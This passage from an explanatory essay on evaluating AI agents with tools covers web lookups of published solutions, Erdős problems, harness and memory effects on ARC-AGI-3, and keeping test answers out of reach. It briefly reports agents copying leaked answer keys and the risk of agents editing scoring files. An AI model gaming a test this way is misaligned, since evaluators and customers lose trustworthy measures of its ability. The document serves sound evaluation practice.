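The conclusion follows from these two premises only if the next real problem also has an answer that someone can look up, as the test item did. A programmer with a new bug in a company's own software can read manuals and discussions of similar bugs, but nobody has published the fix.

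Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, tested how much this matters in research mathematics. They gave seven models 40 problems that were still open going into 2026 but that people or AI systems had since solved. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step. Each model tried every problem without search, with a search of literature from before 6 January 2026, and with the live web. The date limit removed every known solution but left the older mathematics that a researcher would have had.

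| Model | No search | Older literature only | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total (of 280 attempts) | 19 | 15 | 112 |

Searching the older literature didn't help, so the large gain from the live web probably came from finding published solutions. Yao and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice, with different rules for ending a session. They found from the logs that the agent had opened a published solution in 167 of the 181 successes with the live web across both runs. Agents failed all 28 attempts at Erdős Problem 152 without the live web but succeeded in 11 of 14 with it, each time after opening the problem's web page or discussion thread, which linked to a finished proof.

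A rough calculation shows when a live-web score would mislead someone. Let *p* be the share of that person's problems that already have a published solution. *R* is the agent's success rate on those problems, and *D* is its success rate on the rest. Then

expected success = p × R + (1 − p) × D

If the new problems are about as hard as these, *R* for GPT-6.1-sol is 27 out of 40 (67.5%) and *D* is 5 out of 40 (12.5%). A user can expect a success rate of 62%, close to the live-web score, if nine in ten of their problems have published solutions, and 18% if only one in ten does.

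The error is smaller when *R* and *D* are close. Claude Opus 4.8 could apparently have fixed most of the SWE-bench Pro bugs whose solutions it looked up, so its inflated score predicts performance on new bugs much better than GPT-6.1-sol's live-web score predicts performance on new mathematics.

The objection holds when *p* is close to 1, as it is for someone whose computer shows a common error message. A lookup that helps one person can also be useless to another. Someone whose old copy of jq keeps failing because of the bug in Jain's study should install a newer one, but the programmers who first fixed the bug had no newer copy to install.

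Retrieval is also a skill that agents can lack. All 40 problems had published solutions, and 34 had a public Lean proof. Yet with the live web, Qwen3.8-27B solved only two, and even GPT-6.1-sol missed 13. Yao and colleagues treat the live-web condition mainly as a measure of information retrieval, which seems fair.

### The model, its tools and the product

People sometimes disagree about lookups because they are making claims about different things. A researcher may want to know what a model can do by itself. A company that builds software around the model needs to know what the model can do with particular tools. Customers buy a whole product, including its search index, filters, hidden instructions and spending limits.

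Agent scores rarely describe a model alone. Even when the agents in the OpenFrontiers experiment couldn't search, they could run Python and use Lean to test parts of a proof. The seven problems that GPT-6.1-sol solved are therefore evidence of what the model can do with those tools. A claim about a model with "web search" is too vague, because searching older literature and searching the live web gave very different results.

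The rest of the product can matter as much as the tools. With live web access and the same search tool both times, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved six problems when the session ended as soon as the model stopped, and 24 when the harness kept resuming the session. A customer may reasonably count the resuming as part of what the product can do, but a researcher can't credit all 24 solutions to the model.

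Whether a tool is a confound depends on which of these claims is being made, as it did with calculators in the NAEP arithmetic test. A leaked answer key undermines all three kinds of claim about an AI system, because no product will have an answer key for the new problems its customers bring.

### Otto's notebook

All this assumes that people can draw a line between a thinker and a tool. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that the skull is the wrong place to draw it. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, where players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players therefore press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers propose that a process we would call thinking if it happened in the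 head should also count as thinking when it happens outside.

Their best-known example concerns memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered. Four features of the case persuade them:

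- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
- He can get the information directly and without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They consider the requirement of past acceptance debatable, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing.

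Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except perhaps for someone unusually skilled, reliant and trusting. A modern agent comes closer to meeting them, because its search tool takes little effort to use and the harness can make it always available. But agents don't automatically accept what they find, and in the LiveBrowseComp experiments they often ignored documents that supported the right answer. The web also mostly contains what other people have learned, unlike Otto's notebook, which records what he has learned himself. A file of notes that an agent wrote during earlier work would be closer to the notebook.

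A search engine could still be part of how an agent thinks. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that a device someone always carries and uses, such as a calculator, can be part of that person's cognitive processing from the claim that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Gertler finds the second claim more contentious. Someone who accepts only the first could count searching as part of an agent's problem-solving without saying that the agent already knows what is on every page it could open.

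A leaked answer key meets some of the conditions. It can be easy to find, and agents often accept it at once, as Tongyi Deep Research did on the medical benchmarks. But the agent can't rely on the key in later work, because it covers only one test. Similarly, if Otto had consulted a guidebook just once, Clark and Chalmers would be much less inclined to say that he already believed the information in it.

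Even a tool that meets every condition doesn't have to be allowed in every test. If Otto's doctor wants to know how far his disease has progressed, the doctor will ask him to put the notebook away, even if it is part of his mind, because the test is about his brain. Clark and Chalmers allow for this when they call the brain's set of portable resources "of interest in its own right". Their argument supports testing people and agents with the tools they rely on, but an evaluator still has to decide what the test is for.

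### A machine that only looks things up

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that only looks up answers. It takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour. Block's imaginary programmers list them all and keep those in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's reply, it finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on.

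The machine would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever joke, one of the programmers thought of that joke. Block believes the machine lacks richness of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but admits he has no precise account of this richness.

Another of Block's examples is closer to an agent that searches the web. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves on the other's board. Jones will either draw both games or win one and lose the other, which would be a remarkable result for an ordinary player. Block concludes that the games are no evidence of Jones's intelligence, because Jones only passes on the grandmasters' moves. The trick works in any new game, but only with a second grandmaster to copy.

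The stored-table machine would be too large to build. Block assumes about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) considers whether physics allows a machine to pass a Turing test by memorisation. According to Shieber's summary in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), limits on storing and transmitting information mean that such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's intelligence should be judged by its use of language rather than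 its inner workings.

Evaluators can deal with leaked answers without settling this dispute. Block's machine has a reply to every question that fits into an hour, but a key to Humanity's Last Exam covers only 2,500 questions, so new questions are enough to detect a system that relies on the key. Shieber's result makes success on new questions more convincing, because if no physically possible table can sustain a long conversation, a system that keeps answering new questions must be doing more than reciting stored replies. It could still be doing what Jones does. To rule that out, evaluators also need questions whose answers nobody else has made available.

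### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, people drew opposite conclusions from a case in which an AI system had found existing answers. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed thousands of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. The site lists many as "open", but according to The Decoder, this meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke announced that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published solutions that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post.

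Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, went to the other extreme, writing that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". This makes the task sound much easier than it was. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney say they gave the model a link to each problem or a picture of it and asked it to search for a solution, regardless of what the website said. The problem numbers were useless for finding older papers because they did not exist before the website.

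The source for Problem 339 was a 100-page paper cited by about 700 later works, and GPT-5 found the right one on the first attempt. The solution to Problem 515 was in a paper that proved a more general result in different terms and didn't mention Erdős. The solution to Problem 1043 was harder to trace because it was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

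GPT-5 sometimes had to add a step of its own. Problem 750 asks about networks in which every group of *m* points contains nearly *m*/2 points with no links between them. The model found a paper about networks in which nearly all of any *m* points can be split into two sides, with no links within either side. It then deduced, in an easy step that a search engine wouldn't have supplied, that the larger side must contain at least half of those points, which gives the set Erdős wanted.

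GPT-5 had therefore shown that it could recognise an answer to a mathematical question even when the answer used different terms or another language. That ability also works on new questions if someone has already answered them. Recognising the answers was little evidence that GPT-5 could have proved the ten results itself, because it hadn't tried to do so without the papers. In separate work, GPT-5 did contribute a new idea to Problem 848, which helped Sawhney and Sellke build on suggestions from people on Bloom's site and settle the problem.

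Even experts found it hard to tell old solutions from new ones. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a student, announced on Christmas morning 2025 that a language model had solved Problem 333. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, had the same difficulty when they gave a Google DeepMind agent 700 Erdős problems listed as open. They judged 13 of its solutions correct and true to what Erdős meant to ask. Nine of those 13 problems already had solutions. The agent had found five of these in the literature, but seemed to have worked out the other four itself. One of those four problems was almost the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test.

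An agent can therefore derive an answer that is already known. The four rediscoveries are evidence that the agent could solve such problems, but not that it could advance mathematics. Feng and colleagues checked the agent's logs to make sure it hadn't copied the published proofs, but they couldn't rule out that it had learned them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

AI systems have since solved problems that really were open. In January 2026, Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known 1946 claim about points in the plane. On 1 August, OpenAI published results on ten more open problems, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that all ten came with proofs in Lean.

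*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) then tested this ability under controlled conditions. It gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. The models had no internet access but could search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, including a problem that Erdős had posed in 1931. Astra had no published solutions to copy, although its proofs may combine known methods, as many human proofs do.

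### Would it work on a new item?

For any lookup, an evaluator can ask whether the same method would find the answer to a new item of the same kind, using only the tools named in the claim. This table gives examples of how the question applies.

| Route to the answer | New item of the same kind | Would it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the software's manual | A bug that nobody has fixed | Often |
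| Copying the fix from the project's later history | A bug that nobody has fixed | No |
| Finding a treatment in a medical handbook | Another patient with a rare infection | Usually |
| Finding the exam question on a homework site | Another patient with a rare infection | No |
| Finding a forgotten proof in an old journal | A problem that someone has solved | Often |
| Finding a forgotten proof in an old journal | A problem that nobody has solved | No |

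The last two rows describe the same search but have different answers because they concern different claims. The search supports a claim that GPT-5 can find existing solutions, but not Weil's claim that it can solve unsolved problems. The evaluator should therefore decide what counts as the same kind of item before looking at the results. Otherwise, they can easily choose a definition that makes a score look good or bad.

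A reader can often apply the question to a single transcript by thinking it through. For a total score, the evaluator needs actual new items and should leave the search tool on, so that the agent can find what a person at work would find. OpenFrontiers does this with its search of older literature, and FrontierMath Erdős does it with offline papers.

The 40 OpenFrontiers problems are known to have solutions, but some of the tested models may have learned those solutions in training, or their developers' other models may have produced them. Yao and colleagues report separate results without the affected problems, which leaves only 15 for the two OpenAI models. The FrontierMath Erdős problems avoid this weakness because nobody had solved them, but some may be beyond any current mathematician or impossible to settle in Lean. A score of zero could therefore mean either that a model is weak or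 that the problems are too hard.

New test items are much easier to find for ordinary work. A company choosing a coding agent can test it on bugs that the company's programmers have just fixed in private code, using a copy of the code without the fixes or later history. The agent can then use the whole web without finding those fixes, and the company already knows that each bug can be fixed.

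## Can missing tools or an unsuitable set-up hide an ability?

When a company tests an agent on unpublished bugs from its own code, the agent can't pass by copying a published fix. But a failure doesn't prove that the agent is unable to fix the bug, because it may have run out of time, lost its record of what it had already tried, or lacked a program that every employee has. If the set-up caused the failure, the low score reflects what Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty, which is difficulty unrelated to the skill being tested.

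### Accommodations in schools

Schools have long faced this problem when testing pupils with disabilities. An *accommodation* changes how a pupil takes a test to remove an irrelevant demand. For example, a pupil with dyslexia may have the text of a mathematics problem read aloud, and one who writes slowly may get extra time. In *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests*, Sireci calls an accommodated standardised test "the ultimate psychometric oxymoron", because a standardised test is supposed to be fair by having everyone take it under the same conditions.

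The same accommodation, such as reading the text aloud, can be harmless in one test and distort the results of another. A pupil who hears a mathematics problem read aloud still has to do the mathematics. In a reading test, though, hearing the passage means the pupil does less of the reading. This distorts the result if the tested skill includes recognising written words, but perhaps not if it covers only comprehension. NAGB, the board that oversees NAEP, lists ways to decide such cases, including defining the tested skill precisely, asking subject experts how the accommodation affects it, and running experiments.

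Many of these experiments look for *differential boost*, an idea from Phillips (1994). Researchers test pupils who face the barrier and pupils who don't, with and without the accommodation, and compare the gains:

differential boost = gain of pupils who face the barrier − gain of other pupils

If the accommodation removes only the barrier, it should help the first group much more than the second. Under a stricter version, the *interaction hypothesis*, the second group shouldn't gain at all. The invented example below shows average scores out of 100 on a mathematics test.

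| Change to the test | Pupils with dyslexia | Other pupils | Differential boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text read aloud | 50 → 64 | 70 → 72 | 12 |
| Extra time | 50 → 60 | 70 → 78 | 2 |
| Answer key | 50 → 100 | 70 → 100 | 20 |

Reading aloud helps pupils with dyslexia much more than other pupils, a difference called the differential boost. Extra time helps everyone by a similar amount, so the time limit was probably holding everyone back, and a longer limit for the whole class would be fairer than an exception for a few. But the answer key produces the largest differential boost, because the pupils with dyslexia started lower and had more points to gain, so a large boost is not enough to justify an accommodation. One remedy is to compare pupils who had the same score without help. The answer key would then raise both groups' scores equally, while reading aloud should still help the pupils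 with dyslexia more.

Some experiments fit the strict hypothesis well. Researchers in Texas randomly assigned third-graders to take the state reading test either in the usual way or in two sessions, with an adult reading out the proper nouns and the questions. Only the pupils with dyslexia benefited. Their odds of passing rose sevenfold, so if 20% would have passed without help, about 64% would pass with it.

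The wider evidence is mixed. Sireci and colleagues reviewed 40 studies for the National Academies' *Keeping Score for All* (2004). In a version published the next year, Sireci, Scarpati and Li concluded that the interaction hypothesis was too strict, because pupils without disabilities also tended to gain from extra time, though generally less. *The Effects of Testing Accommodations on Students' Performances and Reactions to Testing* tested 170 fourth- and eighth-graders with and without accommodations. Accommodations raised overall scores in mathematics and reading, and the gain in reading was larger for pupils with disabilities. Some changes, such as simplified dictionaries and easier ways to record answers, don't seem to raise the scores of pupils with disabilities.

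Schools can also give too much help. *Assessing Students With Disabilities in Kentucky* (Koretz and Hamilton, 1999) describes apparently excessive use of accommodations and implausibly high average scores for some groups of pupils with disabilities. The accommodations had probably gone beyond removing obstacles unrelated to the skills being tested and raised some pupils' scores above their actual level of skill.

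### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows or can do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines. A person and a machine may score differently because their abilities differ, or because the test limits how one of them can show an ability they both have.

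One of Firestone's examples is a set of images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that image-recognition systems confidently label as everyday objects. The systems have to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "a meaningless pattern". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the machine's labels too, people tended to pick the same ones, so some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from the answers each was allowed to give.

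Firestone advises giving people and machines similar limits, or adapting the task to each. Tests designed for people need this care too, because Massachusetts pupils lost points when their test moved from paper to computer.

A weakness of this distinction is that anyone can defend a favourite model by saying that it had the competence but something in the test kept it from showing it. That defence is weak unless they identify the obstacle and the model succeeds once it is removed.

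### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers at Apple started the best-known argument of this kind in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). They tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

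Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds dropped to zero. The Apple researchers took this collapse as a limit of the models' reasoning, and two other results supported that interpretation. The reasoning models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they were well below their output limit. Giving the models the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi also made little difference.

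Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the test had measured how much the models could write. A tower of 15 disks needs 32,767 moves, far more than would fit in an answer. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they wrote one that worked. Lawsen also pointed out that Apple's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three have no solution. Apple had counted the models' answers to these as failures.

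Lawsen later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but its point about the impossible puzzles was right. Its point about length is only partly right. If a move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments in which models write), a solution for ten disks needs about 10,000 tokens and one for 13 disks about 82,000. Apple allowed 64,000, so the models could not have written out solutions for the largest towers, but they were already failing at around ten disks, where the solution would have fitted.

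Long answers are also difficult for another reason. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, then

chance of a perfect solution = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 77% for eight disks and 36% for ten. At 99%, it is 8% for eight disks and almost zero for ten. A small, constant error rate can therefore make the score collapse suddenly, even if the model never stops understanding the puzzle. These errors matter if the test is meant to measure whether the model can carry out a thousand steps correctly, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model can find a method.

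A working program isn't conclusive evidence of reasoning either. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks, so a model may have remembered the program. Apple's own finding that supplying the method didn't help suggests that the models had trouble carrying it out, which is the part of the task that a program does for them.

Two later papers separated the explanations better. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that no single answer was too long. The models still had trouble at about eight disks. But once the impossible river crossings were removed, models easily solved versions with more than 100 pairs. Apple's Tower of Hanoi result therefore reflected a real weakness, while its river-crossing result was misleading because the test included puzzles with no solution. *Thinking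 Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for the same puzzles, and reasoning models then did better than ordinary ones at every level of difficulty. This is good evidence that training a model to reason helps it use tools, but it doesn't show that the model could have done the same work without them.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

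### Time limits on Terminal-Bench

A harness can hide an ability just by being slow. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re studied this by running the same OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in two harnesses, OpenAI's own Codex and the more generic Terminus-2. Switching from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points.

When the researchers raised the budget for each task, the gap closed. They concluded that the harness had slowed the models down but had not made them less capable. A pupil who writes slowly can likewise catch up when given more time. If the test is meant to show whether a model can do the tasks at all, the time limit added difficulty unrelated to that ability. But a customer who pays for the time, or who needs a server repaired within minutes, would consider the slower harness a real fault.

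Buchanan and colleagues also found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, such as instructions that demanded too much, scoring programs that checked too little, and software that had changed since the benchmark's release. After they fixed these defects, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. The agents' ranking hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.958), so the defects mainly affected the level of the scores.

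### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent effect of this kind concerns memory. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal, so they have to explore, work out how the game behaves and then plan a way to win. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and the foundation's testing showed that people can solve all of them.

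The score depends on efficiency as well as success. It compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for the people who completed that level. A model scores 100% if it completes every level in no more actions than the median. People can score below 100% because some take more actions than the median and many don't complete every level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

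In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize keeps for testing. The score surprised OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics, so the company looked at how the test ran. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies two causes. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

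OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old history, it used *compaction*, which summarizes it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it also had other reasons for the changes. Its models learn during training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and customers use them with both settings on.

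François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, even though different settings for different companies' models made comparisons less equal.

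ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward any notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing memory. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the private reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at six settings for how much the model reasons.

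| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter did better than the standard harness even though its run at the max setting cost less, about $17,000 against $26,000. Oddly, the model did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the standard harness keeps.

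Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter in November and 70.3% with the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a wider gap, 97.5% against 49.8%. The choice of harness can also change which model looks best. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by roughly ten points. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, which is slightly below Astra's 100%. ARC Prize scores a single run, so that small difference may be due to chance.

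The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. That is a good reason not to compare scores across harnesses, but the headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction, and it reached only 38.3%. Sol was tested on the public games, which ARC Prize says are harder than the ones it keeps private, but the difference in difficulty is far too small to explain a 60-point gap. Most of the improvement since July must have come from the model, and the adapter allowed the score to reflect it.

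### Removing a barrier or supplying the answer

Differential boost would be a convenient way to judge which harnesses are fair, if it worked. Each model would take the test in both harnesses, and a change of harness would count as an accommodation if it mainly helped the models that faced a barrier.

It is hard to tell which models those are. A psychologist can diagnose dyslexia before a pupil sits the mathematics test, but people often infer a model's barrier from the low score they want to explain, which makes the argument circular. OpenAI partly avoided this, because anyone could check that the harness was deleting the model's reasoning, whatever the model scored.

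Gains alone are as misleading here as they were for the invented answer key, because a file with the winning moves would have produced much the same table as the adapter did in the Astra results. The adapter raised every setting to between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the settings that started lowest gained the most.

A better version would compare tasks instead of models. If lost memory is the barrier, restoring it should help a lot in long games and very little in games that end before the harness deletes anything important. An answer key would raise scores equally in both. The evaluator would pick short and long games on which the model starts with about the same score, so that both have equal room to improve. The same design works for a time limit, with quick and slow tasks in place of short and long games.

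Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether the barrier was separate from the skill being tested. ARC Prize says that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve these games with only the notes it decides to keep, which would make choosing what to write down part of the skill. That is reasonable to test, since people do it when they hand work over to a colleague, and Fable 5.2's higher score on the standard harness suggests that some models are better at it than others. But the people who set the human baseline never had to choose what to write down, because they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that it tries to give people and AI systems the same procedure, and the adapter comes closer to doing that. For a claim about how well a model learns an unfamiliar game, deleting its reasoning looks like a barrier,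 and the adapter's score is the better evidence.

The adapter gives back only the model's own work, with nothing about the games that the model hadn't seen or thought of itself. By contrast, a hand-crafted harness that Duke University researchers helped to test evidently contained much of the solution to one game. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on a game that the harness's builders knew, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

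Some harnesses fall between these and supply a method. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes Schema, which has a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. Some of that gain comes from a generous rule that gave games scoring below 80 a second run at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Most of the gain is probably real, and unlike the hand-crafted harness, Schema isn't tied to one game.

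Still, ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure whether a model can figure out for itself how a game works, and Schema does more than remove a barrier, because it tells the model how to go about this. A company that wants the games won can use the Schema score as it stands, but the score is weaker evidence that the model would have thought of the method. By contrast, when ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness where it could execute code, the model wrote its own maze solver for one game without being told to, and added separate programs for combat and for moving guards as it met them. ARC Prize nevertheless describes that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its baseline had no code interpreter.

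## How should a test with tools be designed, scored and reported?

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 are both accurate, but they support different claims. An evaluator therefore needs to decide which claim the test should support before choosing the tools. CAISI's January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, similarly has evaluators define their objective and select a benchmark first, then run the test, and then analyse and report the results.

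The claim largely determines what the agent may use:

| Claim | Tools to allow | What to keep out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows enough medicine to diagnose a patient | None | Every outside source |
| The agent can repair a bug that nobody has fixed | Command line, manuals, software installation | The fix, later versions, the scoring tests |
| One agent searches better than another | The same search tool and documents for both | Copies of the test |
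| Customers can rely on the product's answers | Everything in the product, including the live web | Copies of the test |

Many benchmarks leave this choice to whoever runs them. CAISI left internet access open when it ran SWE-bench Verified, then learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they had run it offline. It had to rely on the transcripts because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state a preferred set-up. CAISI now asks benchmark makers to publish the tools and rules for each test.

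### Keeping answers out of reach

New questions are the most direct protection against leaked answers, but only until someone publishes them. Keeping the questions private makes that protection last longer. In July 2026, NIST started a voluntary programme called the AI Technology Evaluation, which tests models on unseen data in an isolated environment. Defense One (2026) reports that the programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

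Private questions still have to be sent to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has to find a hosting company that keeps none of the data when it runs its private tasks on openly available models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Published scores also reveal information about the hidden questions. A developer who submits hundreds of slightly different versions of a model, and keeps whichever scores best, gradually fits the model to those questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, another chapter of the textbook on AI evaluation, describes a remedy called the Ladder. The evaluator publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. The full method also adds random noise to this margin. With a margin of one point and a best score of 70, a submission that scores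 70.6 gets 70 back, so its developer learns almost nothing. The drawback is that small but real improvements go unrecorded.

Regularly replacing the questions isn't enough either. A school could write a new arithmetic paper every week, but if every paper tested only two-digit multiplication, pupils would soon practise that and neglect division. The Stanford chapter recommends also hiding how the evaluator generates the questions, while publishing the definition of the skill and some practice sets. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator. OpenAI could find serious faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it examined because it had the problems and their tests, which outsiders don't have for a private benchmark.

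An evaluator testing search can replace the web with a fixed collection of documents. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a collection for the BrowseComp test. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Student annotators checked the pages and looked for more where the evidence was incomplete. The researchers then added pages from related searches as distractions. The collection has 100,195 documents, averaging about six supporting and 76 distracting documents per question.

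This took 14 annotators more than 400 hours, and the researchers kept only 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. They dropped 124 because o3 supplied no usable evidence, 137 because they couldn't copy a necessary page, and 175 during the human check. The remaining questions may favour o3 and similar models, since o3 had to find most of the evidence, though it was given the answers.

A list of allowed sites takes less work. CAISI found that agents in security tests used the internet to install software and to consult manuals, crib sheets and a database of factored numbers. It considered all of these uses legitimate. It now runs coding tests offline and lets agents in security tests install software and visit approved sites. However, an evaluator can easily leave a useful site off the list, and an approved site may contain the solution, as package registries can for coding tests.

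Removing solutions from the test environment takes little effort if the evaluator knows where they are. CAISI recommends deleting later project history and configuration files that reveal solutions, and preventing agents from editing scoring files. But a new model may look in a place that nobody checked, and some solutions are beyond the evaluator's control. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

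Repairs like these make old and new scores hard to compare. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to indicate how much evaluators must redo. The first number changes when they must run the test again, for example because the tasks or tools have changed. If only the second changes, they can regrade the old attempts, and if only the third changes, they can keep the old scores.

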